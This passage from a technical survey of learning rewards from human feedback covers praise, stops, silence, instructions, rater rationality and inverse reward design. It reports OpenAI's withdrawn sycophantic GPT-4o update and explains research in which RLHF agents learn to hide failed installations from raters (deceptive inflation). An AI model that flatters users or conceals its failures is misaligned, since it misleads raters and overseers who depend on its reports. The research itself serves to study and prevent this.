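Praise also depends on what the person is used to. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants learned beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and watched it behave that way for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. The table shows how people rated the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

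| The dog's earlier behaviour | What the "alright" route was by comparison | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad: straight across the green squares | An improvement | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright: a long way round | No change | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: the shortest permitted route | A step backwards | −10.8 | −18 |

So people praised a step if they had seen worse and criticized the same step if they had not. A system that treats praise as a fixed property of the action can't account for this difference.

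MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback reflects an action's advantage over the learner's current behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from state s onward. Once a good action becomes a habit, its advantage falls to zero, which explains why people gradually stop praising things a pupil has mastered. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, praise for the early steps on the path fell steadily, though it was still clearly above zero after a week of perfect performances.

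The advantage formula fits the table only partly. It predicts a rating of zero for a dog that hasn't changed and the harshest rating for one that has got worse. But people were already critical of the dog that hadn't changed, and the difference between the lower two rows was not statistically significant. Perhaps people training a dog expect it to improve and are disappointed when it doesn't.

Jeon and colleagues allow for this by grounding punishment in what the person had expected, but the system must then guess that expectation. Suppose the robot in the living room takes the detour, worth 0.5, and the person says "good". With the other numbers as in the off-switch example, the praise raises the probability that the vase matters from 0.5 to 0.71 if the person had expected the robot to go past the vase. If they had expected it to stand still, which is worth 0 whether or not the vase matters,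 the praise is equally likely in both cases and the probability stays at 0.5.

Misreading the baseline can undo what a robot has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues compared their algorithm, COACH, with an older one, TAMER, which treats each piece of feedback as a sample of the action's reward. They taught a small wheeled robot to stay put near a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed put. They then gave it a single reward for staying, and under TAMER it drove forward. One reward was less than the robot had come to associate with staying, so TAMER lowered its estimate of the reward for staying. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes an action more likely.

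In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can settle on poor behaviour whether trainers comment on the policy, the reward or the advantage. They proved that a modified version converges for all three kinds of feedback. This version is useful for a trainer who wants one behaviour in one setting. But algorithms of this kind adjust behaviour directly, without estimating a reward that could be combined with other signals or carried over to another setting.

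### Presses that have nothing to do with the path

In the off-switch example, one press raised the probability that the vase matters from 0.5 to 0.77. That calculation assumed that the person was always responding to the robot's path. Suppose that on half of all occasions something else decides what happens, such as a ringing phone or a curious visitor, and that it leads to a press half the time whether or not the vase matters. The probability of a press is then

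0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.691 if the vase matters, and

0.5 × 0.269 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.385 if it doesn't,

so the posterior falls to 0.64.

The system could account for this one press by assuming a less careful person, since a β of about 0.43 also gives 0.64. But the two explanations differ when more is at stake, because the Boltzmann rule makes mistakes rarer when the vase is valuable, while phone calls remain just as common. Suppose the vase is an heirloom, so that the path is worth −20 if it matters, and nobody presses the switch. With β at 0.43, almost everyone who cared would press, so the probability that the vase matters drops to 0.0003. If unrelated events actually decide half of all occasions, it should drop only to 0.29.

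The inference also depends on what the press means. Suppose the person only wants the robot to wait while they move the vase, and this outcome is worth 0.8 under both hypotheses (1 for the finished errand, less 0.2 for the delay). The posterior after a press is then 0.68 instead of 0.77. The wrong grounding affects the robot's behavior more than its posterior, because the robot will stay where it is after the person has cleared the way.

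### Silence

If the person doesn't press, the original calculation lowers the probability that the vase matters to 0.14. If the person was looking away half the time, silence is more likely under both hypotheses (0.56 if the vase matters and 0.87 if it doesn't), and the probability falls only to 0.39, because a silent person may not have seen the path. Someone who presses because of the path must have been watching. Inattention halves the chance of a press under both hypotheses, so the posterior after a press is still 0.77.

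What the robot infers from repeated silence depends heavily on whether it treats each silence as separate evidence. Suppose it goes past the vase ten times and nobody presses the switch. If the person looked up or away independently each time, the probability that the vase matters falls to about 0.01. If there was instead an even chance that the person was out for the whole afternoon, it falls only to 0.49. In the second case, the robot mainly learns that the person was probably out. With β at 1, even someone watching who didn't care about the vase would have pressed the switch by mistake at some point in ten passes, so the probability that nobody was watching rises from 0.5 to 0.98.

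A system that treats silence as approval therefore needs evidence that somebody was paying attention, for example from a camera or a recent spoken command. Without such evidence, the robot's confidence that it is allowed to go past the vase will grow fastest when nobody is supervising it.

### When the stop came

The two-option model ignores how long the person waited before pressing the switch, while Baur and colleagues use the timing. In their model, each action has a shortfall Δ, the difference between its long-run value and that of the best action available, and the chance of a stop at step τ, if there has been none before, is

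h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ · Σ ρ^(τ−t) · Δ(t))

The sum runs over all steps t up to τ. The parameter λ sets how quickly the person loses patience, and ρ, which is at most 1, sets how long they remember earlier mistakes.

Suppose the robot takes three steps, and λ and ρ are both 1. If the vase matters, the shortfalls are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the accumulated shortfall is 0, 0.5 and 1.5, and the chance of a stop is 0 at the first step, 0.39 at the second and 0.78 at the third. If the vase doesn't matter, each of the robot's actions is the best available, so the shortfalls are all zero.

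In this example, silence lowers the probability that the vase matters from 0.5 to 0.12, close to the two-option model's 0.14. But a stop raises it to 1, because the formula assigns zero probability to a person stopping a robot that has done nothing wrong. If the vase doesn't matter and the person presses stop once to answer the phone, the formula rules out the truth.

We can fix this by adding a small chance of an unrelated stop, say 5% at every step. A stop at the third step then raises the probability that the vase matters to 0.91, while a stop at the first step leaves it at 0.5, because the robot hadn't yet done anything to object to. Timing therefore helps to distinguish the motives for a stop, which the two-option model can't do from a single press.

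The two-option model is better in another respect. The shortfall of an action assumes that the robot will behave as well as possible from then on, so a robot heading for the vase has lost very little while it can still swerve. But a person who presses the switch may expect it to carry on straight ahead. The two-option model can represent this because it compares stopping with the robot's actual plan, although it also assumes that the person knows the plan. Many people probably respond both to what a robot has done and to what they think it is about to do, and neither model covers both.

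### What an instruction leaves out

In the earlier example of "keep out of the water", only the pragmatic reading gave the robot a reason to move, because the person could have said "stay where you are" instead. According to Jeon and colleagues, experiments by others show that robots and other systems can perform better when they interpret instructions pragmatically.

But the pragmatic reading depends on the person having considered the other instruction. If "stay where you are" never occurred to them, the robot should have continued to treat the two possibilities as equally likely.

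The same reasoning can also make the robot read too much into what the person left out. Suppose four routes lead to the door, and one of them knocks over the vase. "Go to the door" fits all four routes, and "go to the door and mind the vase" fits only the three that avoid it. Each route is worth 1, except that the one that knocks over the vase is worth −3 if the vase matters. In that case, the short instruction has an average reward of 0 and the long one has 1, so the person gives the short one with probability 0.27. If the vase doesn't matter, both average 1 and the probability is 0.5. A robot that hears "go to the door" therefore lowers its probability that the vase matters from 0.5 to 0.35, because someone who cared about the vase would have been more likely to mention it.

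Most people would find this inference perverse. They don't mention the vase because they assume that anyone crossing a room will avoid breaking things. To them, "go to the door" already excludes the fourth route, so the two instructions mean the same thing and the short one carries no information about the vase. The literal grounding assumes a listener without common sense. Speakers will mention the vase if they share that assumption about the robot but not if they think it is sensible, so the robot needs to know what the speaker believes about it.

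### Traces in a room

People don't state everything they want, so *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) uses the state of a room as evidence of its resident's preferences. If someone has lived with a fragile vase for months and it is still whole, they have presumably been careful not to break it. The paper's algorithm infers the reward of the resident, called Alice, from the state of the room and adds it to the robot's instructions.

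The researchers tested this in small simulated worlds. In one, Alice told the robot to go to a door but forgot to mention the vase on the way, and the robot went around it. In another, the robot had no instructions, but it saw two apples in a basket that had been empty at the start and began to pick apples. In a third, a toy train was running and one of two batteries had disappeared. The robot concluded that Alice wanted the train to run, so it delivered the remaining battery. It also gave batteries a negative reward, because using something up leaves much the same state as deliberately getting rid of it.

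The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. Its being intact didn't show that she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about the vase and walked through it on the way to its goal. Methods that penalise change avoided that vase. Oddly, the robot did better when it was unsure where Alice had started, because it then considered histories in which she could have broken the vase but didn't.

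The robot also has to know how long Alice has been there. If it overestimates the time, it still learns what to leave alone, because a vase that has survived longer is better evidence of care. But it underestimates how much she wants things done, because picking two apples over a whole summer suggests less interest in apples than picking two in ten minutes.

These experiments assume that Alice's choices, apart from random error, served her reward, that she was alone, and that the robot knows how the world works. A real room has other explanations. Suppose that a careful person never breaks the vase, and that a careless one has a 10% chance of breaking it on each crossing of the room. After ten crossings, an intact vase raises the probability that Alice is careful from 0.5 to 0.74. Three rival explanations weaken this inference to different degrees:

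- **Habit.** Alice may always walk on the other side of the room because her desk is there. If the chance of this is one half, whether or not she is careful, the posterior is 0.60.
- **Accident.** Things also end up where they are without anyone wanting them there. The algorithm can handle some of this, because it knows which changes happen by themselves. It gave no value to the position of the moving train, for example. It also allows Alice to make random errors. But it can't recognise an accident of a kind that its model of the world leaves out.
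- **Other people.** If a housemate replaces the vase whenever it breaks, the intact vase shows that the housemate cares and leaves the probability that Alice does at 0.5.

The paper doesn't test these explanations, but it suggests modelling a room as the work of several people who have different tasks and share some background wishes, such as not breaking vases. This would suit a household robot well, because it usually needs to know what not to disturb more than who wants it left alone, but it would work less well for a robot that had to decide whose apples to pick.

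Order is generally better evidence of what people want than disorder is. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance, which somebody must have taken the trouble to arrange. Shoes scattered across the hall might mean that nobody minds the mess, or only that somebody was late for work.

### Reactions from chat users

Chat services receive all these signals at once. Users click thumbs up or thumbs down, send follow-up messages, edit the chatbot's text, or leave. Most of these reactions cost a company nothing to collect, and unlike paid annotators' answers, they come from people with a real task.

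A thumbs-up is a form of praise and has the same uncertain baseline. The user may also give one to thank the chatbot, or because they enjoyed a compliment from it. Since rating is optional, the ratings also depend on who chooses to give them. Suppose an accurate reply satisfies 80% of users and a flattering one satisfies 60%. Satisfied users rate the accurate reply 1% of the time and the flattering one 3% of the time, while dissatisfied users rate either reply 2% of the time. The flattering reply then gets more than twice as many thumbs up, and a slightly higher share of its ratings are positive (69% against 67%), although it satisfied fewer people.

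In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after a few days because the model had become too eager to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such ratings can favour agreeable replies. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because several things changed at once, the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings, but it fits the idea that a thumbs-up partly reflects how a reply makes someone feel.

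Follow-up messages contain more information, but they are harder to ground. "Make it shorter" may be a complaint about the reply or a new wish formed while reading it. If a user rephrases a question, the first answer probably failed. If the user doesn't reply, the answer may have been perfect or useless, and, as with the off switch, the system has no information about whether anyone read to the end.

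An edit is the clearest of these reactions. Like a correction to a robot's path, it shows at least that the user preferred the new version to the original. The system still has to infer where else that preference applies. Someone who deletes a cheerful opening line from a letter of condolence may want one in all their other letters. If the user changes a name or a date, they may be using information the chatbot could not have had, in which case the edit is no evidence of how they like their letters written.

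### Modelling the motive or asking about it

One way to handle these difficulties is to add the rival motives to the model, as in the calculations with the ringing phone and the absent supervisor. The formula changes little, because each motive adds another way for the signal to arise. But someone has to supply figures for how often people press for other reasons, and a single press can't reveal that. The system needs further evidence, such as the timing of the stop or a record of when the phone rang.

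Learning from several kinds of feedback can also compensate for errors in one of them. Baur and colleagues gave their system a wrong value for how readily the person stops the robot. In simulated grids, a system that also learned from comparisons, demonstrations and ratings kept at least 90% of its performance. It did as well when the comparisons or the ratings were misleading, but kept only 38% to 50% when the demonstrations were. The simulated person still stopped the robot because of its behaviour, only more or less readily than the system assumed, so these tests don't show what would happen if many of the stops had other causes.

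The other option is to ask the person, for instance by letting them choose between the original path and the detour. If unrelated events decide on half of all occasions whether the person presses, the probability that the vase matters is 0.64 after the press and rises to 0.81 if the person then chooses the detour.

Jeon and colleagues propose that a robot should choose the kind of feedback it expects to learn most from, after allowing for the burden on the person. The question does well by this standard. If the robot starts from 0.64, asking gives it 0.25 bits of information on average, where one bit would settle a question at even odds. If it instead goes past the vase again and watches for a press from someone who looks away half the time, it can expect only about 0.08 bits, and it puts the vase at risk.

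A robot can't ask about everything, and a person who has to explain every press of the switch will soon stop using it or start answering without thinking. Questions are most useful when the possible explanations call for different actions. If the robot would take the detour anyway, it doesn't need to ask why the person stopped it. The robot can also ask only about explanations it has considered. If it asks whether the person was worried about the vase or the carpet, it won't find out that they were expecting a phone call unless it lets them answer in their own words.

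## Errors that are not random

A system can fit a rationality parameter β to anyone's behaviour. The fitted value is a fair summary of a person's carelessness if their hand sometimes slips on the off switch, but it may mean very little if they wrongly believe that the robot is about to hit the vase.

### The cost of overrating people

Even when mistakes are random, the system needs roughly the right β. In the off-switch example, assuming a β of 5 instead of 1 raised the posterior probability that the person cares about the vase from 0.77 to 0.993 after a single press. If people's real β is 1, 23% of presses come from people who don't care about the vase, but a robot that assumes a β of 5 would calculate that share as less than 1%.

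An inflated β also makes the robot's beliefs shift too far. Suppose the robot goes past the vase twice, and the person presses the switch only one of those times. With β at 1, the robot ends up assigning a probability of 0.35 to the vase mattering. With β at 5, it assigns 0.007, because a person with that β would almost never let the robot past a vase they cared about. Yet people who care about the vase and whose real β is 1 give this mixed response 21% of the time.

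Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) use a short proof in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* to show why overestimating a person's rationality, β, is dangerous. If a person's choice falls short of their best option by g, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−β · g), so a single mistake counts exponentially more against the true reward as the assumed β rises. If a person mistakenly stops a path worth 1 to them, this limit is 0.37 when β is 1 and 0.007 when β is 5. Underestimating β mostly makes the system learn more slowly.

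They also argue that a low β does no harm with a person who never errs, because the true reward remains one of the best-fitting rewards whatever β the system assumes. This is too strong. Suppose such a person presses the switch, and the path is worth −2 to them. With β at 1, the system gives the press a probability of 0.88 if the path is worth −2, but nearly 1 if the vase is an heirloom and the path is worth −20. A system that sets β too low can therefore exaggerate how much people care. The advice to err on the low side still seems right, since a needless detour usually does less harm than a confident mistake.

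### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues tried measuring β instead of setting it to 1 or some other fixed value for every kind of feedback, as most systems did at the time. In simulations on small grids, they gave the simulated person a known reward function, recorded the feedback, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. They calibrated β on four reward functions, with five pieces of feedback on each. The system then had to use five more pieces of feedback to infer an unknown reward from 1,000 candidates.

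When simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule but made many mistakes, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the default of 1, and nearly the same regret as the true β. This held for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. The researchers then simulated people with systematic biases and tested whether a fitted β could make up for them. The table shows the results for demonstrations.

| Bias | What the simulated person does | Did fitting β reduce regret? |
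|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Gives too little weight to later rewards | Yes |
| Extremal bias | Attends to the most intense moment and neglects the rest | Yes |
| Optimism or pessimism | Misjudges how likely good and bad outcomes are | No |

Even where fitting β helped, the system often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. Fitting failed for optimism partly because the best-fitting β varied from one reward function to another, so a value calibrated on known rewards didn't carry over to the unknown one. When the optimism was extreme, no reward function explained the behaviour well. With extreme myopia, the system couldn't identify the true reward function because nearly all of them explained the behaviour about equally well.

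Knowing the type of bias can matter more than whether people are biased. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) gave one system the correct model of each simulated person's bias, while another always used the Boltzmann rule with β at 10. Using the wrong model did far more damage than the biases did when the system had the correct model. With the correct model, some biases even helped the system infer the reward.

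Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations and did not worsen what it learned from comparisons, where people were already close to perfect. The study is too small to show how large the gain would be elsewhere. Fitting β also depended on telling people which reward to pursue, and the researchers acknowledge that this kind of calibration may be difficult in other settings.

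Their most surprising result is that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people act very suboptimally, even if β is the same for both.

Suppose, for example, that there are 100 routes and four equally likely hypotheses. Under each hypothesis, a different route is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. The system can ask the person for a demonstration or for a comparison between two of the four routes that could be worth 1.

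| β | Information from a demonstration | Information from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 10 | 1.99 bits | 0.50 bits |

A careful person demonstrates the one good route, which identifies the correct hypothesis, but a careless person usually demonstrates one of the 96 routes that are worthless under every hypothesis, which gives the system no information. A comparison excludes those routes. The usual advice to begin with demonstrations and refine with comparisons, which simulations by Jeon and colleagues had supported, therefore holds only for people who are good at demonstrating. A system that overestimates its users' skill will also ask them for demonstrations when comparisons would be more informative.

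### When small errors in the model matter

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The paper measures the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its probability under the model, averaged over the actions people actually take. The divergence is zero when the model is perfect.

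Hong and colleagues have a discouraging result for continuous actions, such as the angle at which someone steers. For any model of human behavior and any set of recorded demonstrations, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state and for every reward, and whose most probable actions are exactly the recorded ones. Yet when the system infers this person's reward, the squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible.

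The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact angles in the recording. A sharp spike in probability at 12.3 degrees hardly affects how often the person steers between 12 and 13 degrees, so the model still describes the person very well. But the system fits its reward only to the recorded angles, where the model is wrong. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in human psychology would put the spikes exactly at those angles.

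The encouraging result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter increases, an action that has begun to lose favour must not regain it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate has become better still. If the condition holds for both the person and the model, with a constant c that measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve, then

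expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

where the average covers the states that the person actually visits. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. In grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, however, they found that small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward, including for a bias that they derived from human demonstrations.

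How reassuring this limit is depends on c. In the off-switch example, with β at 1 and the path's worth as the unknown parameter, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a press. If the path could be worth anything from −2 to 2, the factor 2/c is 19. If it could be worth as little as −10, a press would be almost certain at that value, and the factor would be about 44,000, so the limit would still be linear but would rule out little.

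The theorem also assumes that correct modelling would single out one true reward, so it does not address the problem of distinguishing a person's reward from their irrationality. It bounds the error in the inferred reward rather than in the robot's behaviour, because a new environment can always amplify a small disagreement between two reward functions. Within those limits, better models of people lead to more accurate inferred rewards, but the errors in the rest of this section are often too large for the theorem to be useful.

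### False beliefs about the world

Researchers have long suspected that people's feedback reflects what they believe about the world as well as what they want. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomized trial with 211 people, most of them undergraduates. Participants helped an elf plan routes to a cookie across 6-by-12 grids with holes. They never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't find out whether she would slip.

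Every participant had the same goal, to reach the cookie without falling. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to grassy or icy scenery and recorded their initial beliefs and behaviour. They then randomly gave each participant one of two instructions. One described the ground as stable, so that the edge of a hole was completely safe. The other described it as extremely slippery, so that Elfie could fall if her route passed an edge.

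Next, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes. They then gave five rounds each of three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, dragged points on a planned route to correct it, and placed obstacles that blocked Elfie's planned route and made her find another way. The researchers scored this feedback by whether the resulting routes were closer to the best routes for slippery ground or for stable ground.

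The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that people who read the safe instruction saw less risk, or favoured routes closer to the holes.

| Effect | Grassy scenery | Icy scenery |
|---|---|---|
| Safe instruction on perceived risk | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Safe instruction on feedback, through perceived risk | −0.59 (95% interval −0.92 to −0.29) | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) |
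| Safe instruction on feedback, by other routes | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The instruction shifted people's feedback by about one standard deviation in either scenery (the sum of the lower two rows), although it did not change their goal. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so this shift is strong evidence that a description of the world can change feedback.

The division between the two rows is less certain. Shaheen and colleagues did not randomize the beliefs, and they measured them with a single question on a five-point scale. The remaining effect may come from beliefs that the question missed, or from participants who took the instruction as a hint about which route to choose. The researchers tried to avoid giving such a hint by describing the ground without telling people what to do. They also found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so asking for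 corrections instead of comparisons probably wouldn't remove the problem.

The trial measured feedback but did not infer a reward from it. The living room example shows what could happen if it had. Suppose the robot's path clears the vase by half a metre, but the person wrongly thinks the robot will hit it. They only want to avoid a collision, so the path is actually worth 1 to them. The system assumes they know the path is safe, so it reads each press as evidence that they dislike having the robot anywhere near the vase, which would make the path worth −2.

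After five presses with β at 1, the odds in favour of this wrong conclusion are 377 to 1. Lowering β to 0.1 only delays the error, since about 40 presses then give the same odds.

### Events the rater doesn't see

People can also know how the world works and still miss part of what happened. An AI agent that installs software or searches the web does most of its work out of sight, and the person who rates it may see only a summary. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what RLHF teaches an agent under these conditions.

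In one example, an agent has to install software, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can try the installation normally, try it with error messages suppressed, or skip it. If the log shows no output, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried it and hid a failure.

Suppose a failure with a visible error is worth −2, a hidden failure −3 (because it is harder to repair), and a skipped installation 0. A trusting rater who sees a silent log thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden failure and a 70% chance that the installation was skipped, so the rater values the log at −0.9 on average. With β at 1, this rater prefers a hidden failure to a visible one 75% of the time, and the agent learns to hide its errors.

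More suspicion causes a different problem. If raters think there is a 90% chance that a silent log hides a failure, they value the log at −2.7, lower than a visible error. An agent that sensibly skips an installation likely to fail then gets lower ratings than one that tries and visibly fails. When Lang and colleagues simulated a rater this suspicious in a case where skipping was best, standard training produced an agent that attempted the installation.

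They call the first outcome deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the agent gives up real reward to avoid looking bad. They prove that when raters see only part of what happened, and the same events always look the same, an agent that does best by the ratings but not in reality must show at least one of the two. The argument is short. For any behaviour,

apparent reward = true reward + average overestimate − average underestimate

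This agent has a higher apparent reward but a lower true reward than an agent that is really the best. So the rater either overestimates it more than it does the best agent, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is overjustification.

In the terms of reward-rational choice, the system uses the wrong grounding, because it maps each log to what actually happened instead of what the rater believes happened. Lang and colleagues corrected this in simulations where the system knew the rater's beliefs exactly. The corrected version found the best behaviour in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed to find it.

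One of those three successes was luck, by the researchers' own account, because even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs may not be enough to work out the reward from the ratings. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The rating therefore depends only on the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A reward function that gave an extremely high value to success with suppressed messages could match every rating and still teach the agent to suppress them.

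Lang and colleagues prove that when no such ambiguity exists, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. But a real system would have to learn those beliefs, which differ between raters. In the log example, it would usually be easier to show the rater the hidden error.

### People who are still learning

A person may also choose badly because they haven't yet found out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of a film service whose user tries several genres before discovering that they prefer thrillers. The service sees what the user watches but not how much they enjoy it. How much it can learn depends on how the user's mistakes decrease over time.

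One model assumes only that the user has no regret in the long run, meaning their average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The service can then learn the user's favourite by assuming the last thing they chose is the best, but it can't reliably learn anything more. Someone who watches a thriller every evening has no regret whether thrillers are much better than everything else or all genres are equally good. The paper proves that every prediction method keeps getting the full reward wrong for at least one such user.

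A Boltzmann chooser reveals more, because the frequency of their mistakes shows how much better one option is than another. The other model assumes that the user follows the Boltzmann rule with estimates of the reward that improve over time. The service can then work backwards from how often they choose each option:

inferred reward of a = (1 / β) × (log of a's share of choices − average of the logs for all options)

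This fixes the average reward at zero, which does no harm. Early experiments distort the result, but the distortion shrinks as the user makes more choices. Suppose a user with β = 1 prefers thrillers to comedies by a reward of 2, but chooses between them at random for the first 20 evenings. On average, the service would infer a gap of about 1.4 after 100 evenings and about 1.9 after 1,000.

The paper proves a limit on this method's error. If the user's own errors shrink fast enough, the average prediction error goes to zero. These results are purely theoretical and require the service to know β. They also assume that the user eventually learns the truth, but a person who never lets the robot past the vase won't find out that it would have missed the vase.

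### Close calls and hidden differences

When raters split evenly between two replies, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that the replies are equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out another possibility. One reply may be much better for a reason that hardly anyone notices, such as a subtle false claim in a fluent answer. Xing models the log-odds of each answer as

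log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β · (true reward of A − true reward of B)

Here β measures how much attention the rater gives to this pair, and η is a default tendency, such as favoring longer replies. If attention is the same for every pair, β harmlessly rescales the reward, but if it varies, the fitted reward can rank replies wrongly even when most people answer every question correctly.

Unlike in the example of the three routes, everyone in Xing's example wants the same thing. A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. At one level of attention that fits the example, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because the flaw in C is obvious only beside B. The majority picks the better option in every pair. But the fitted ranking again follows the average share of the votes, which is 64% for B and 60% for A, so B ranks first.

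Methods that give each comparison its own β try to deal with this, but they need information from outside the answers. Xing proves that no number of answers alone can separate reward, attention and default tendencies. Even when the system knows about inattention, it needs more answers to establish which of two replies is better. The number needed grows with 1/β² when β is small, so raters who are half as attentive must answer about four times as many questions.

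Xing looked for these effects in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Cycles, like the earlier one among three replies, accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. If a single score for each model explained the votes, chance would have produced about 2.5%, and a difference this large would be unlikely (p = 0.008).

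The votes are weak evidence about attention, though, because people who disagree also produce cycles. The single score also loses very little accuracy, about 0.003 bits per vote. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the excess was no longer significant at the 5% level.

Response times may help show how much two options differ. In an older experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single answer carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and almost none about how much closer. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference.

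Xing recommends that annotation platforms record response times to help distinguish close calls from hidden differences. The experiment shows that response time tracks visible differences, like the one between the bars, but whether it also tracks hidden ones still has to be tested. A rater who misses a false claim in a fluent answer might hesitate as long as they would over two equally good replies, or might choose quickly because one reply reads better.

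### Noticing that no reward fits

A system that can't prevent these errors might still detect them. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose using β as a sign of them. For example, a person keeps pushing a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's candidate rewards don't include distance from the table, so the pushes look like poor choices under all of them.

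A robot with a fixed β would settle on whichever candidate reward fits the pushes best, even if none fits well. Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot estimate β together with the reward. If no candidate explains the pushes, the estimate of β falls, and the pushes then hardly change the robot's beliefs about the reward. If some candidate explains them well, the estimate stays high and the robot learns as usual. They tested the method on a robot arm with both demonstrations and corrections, but only for tasks with a few candidate features.

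The living-room example shows both the strength and the weakness of this idea. The path that clears the vase by half a metre is worth 1 if the person minds only collisions and −2 if they dislike having the robot near the vase at all. Suppose the robot starts by assigning equal probability to these two preferences, and equal probability to a β of 0.1 and a β of 5.

Over ten passes, the person presses five times because of phone calls and other distractions. Neither reward would lead a careful person to press on half the passes, so the robot becomes practically certain that β is 0.1. Its probability that the person dislikes having it nearby stays at 0.49, so it has correctly learned almost nothing about the reward.

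Now suppose the person falsely believes the robot will hit the vase, and presses all ten times. A careful person who disliked having the robot nearby would do the same. The probability that β is 5 rises to 0.997, and the probability of the wrong reward rises above 0.999. The robot gets no warning because the person's mistake is consistent, and it interprets this consistency as care.

The method therefore misses any error that some wrong reward explains well, which can include short-sightedness. In a grid world that Chan and colleagues describe, a large reward lies at the top and a smaller one at the bottom. A person who looks no more than four steps ahead notices only the smaller reward and walks to it. A system that assumes they saw both infers that the bottom is worth nearly as much to them as the top.

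A larger set of candidate rewards makes this worse, because one of them is more likely to fit any given mistake. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest collecting more varied feedback, hoping that no single wrong reward will explain all of it. The short-sighted person's error would show if they started close enough to the top to notice the larger reward. The robot would have to pass the vase safely while the person watched to expose their false belief about it, but someone who presses the switch every time prevents this. The robot could instead show them its planned path with the half-metre gap marked and ask whether they still object.

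## Inverse reward design: a written reward read as evidence

A designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind, but the robot will meet others. The function gives every trajectory a number, so the robot could simply pursue it in those situations too. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) instead treats the written function as one more signal from a person whose true reward the robot can't see.

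In the paper's main example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she rewards the robot for arriving quickly and penalises it for driving on grass. The robot then ends up somewhere with lava. Alice's reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

The paper assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward the more true reward it leads to in the training environment. The proxy therefore describes good behaviour only in the setting she had in mind. In a park without lava, reward functions with and without a lava penalty produce the same driving. Alice had no reason to prefer either, so the missing penalty isn't evidence that she would accept driving through lava.

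### A choice among reward functions

Under this assumption, the proxy is a reward-rational choice. Alice chooses from all the reward functions she might have written, and each one stands for the behaviour it produces in the training environment. The robot considers what else she could have written, just as it does when it reads an instruction pragmatically.

Two reward functions now have different jobs. The proxy r̃ determines what the robot does, and the true reward r determines how good that is. Let V(r̃, r) be the average true reward of the robot's behaviour in the training environment when it pursues r̃. The Boltzmann rule then gives

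P(r̃ | r) = exp(β · V(r̃, r)) / Z(r), where Z(r) = Σ exp(β · V(r̃′, r))

The sum runs over every proxy r̃′ that Alice could have written. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over true rewards:

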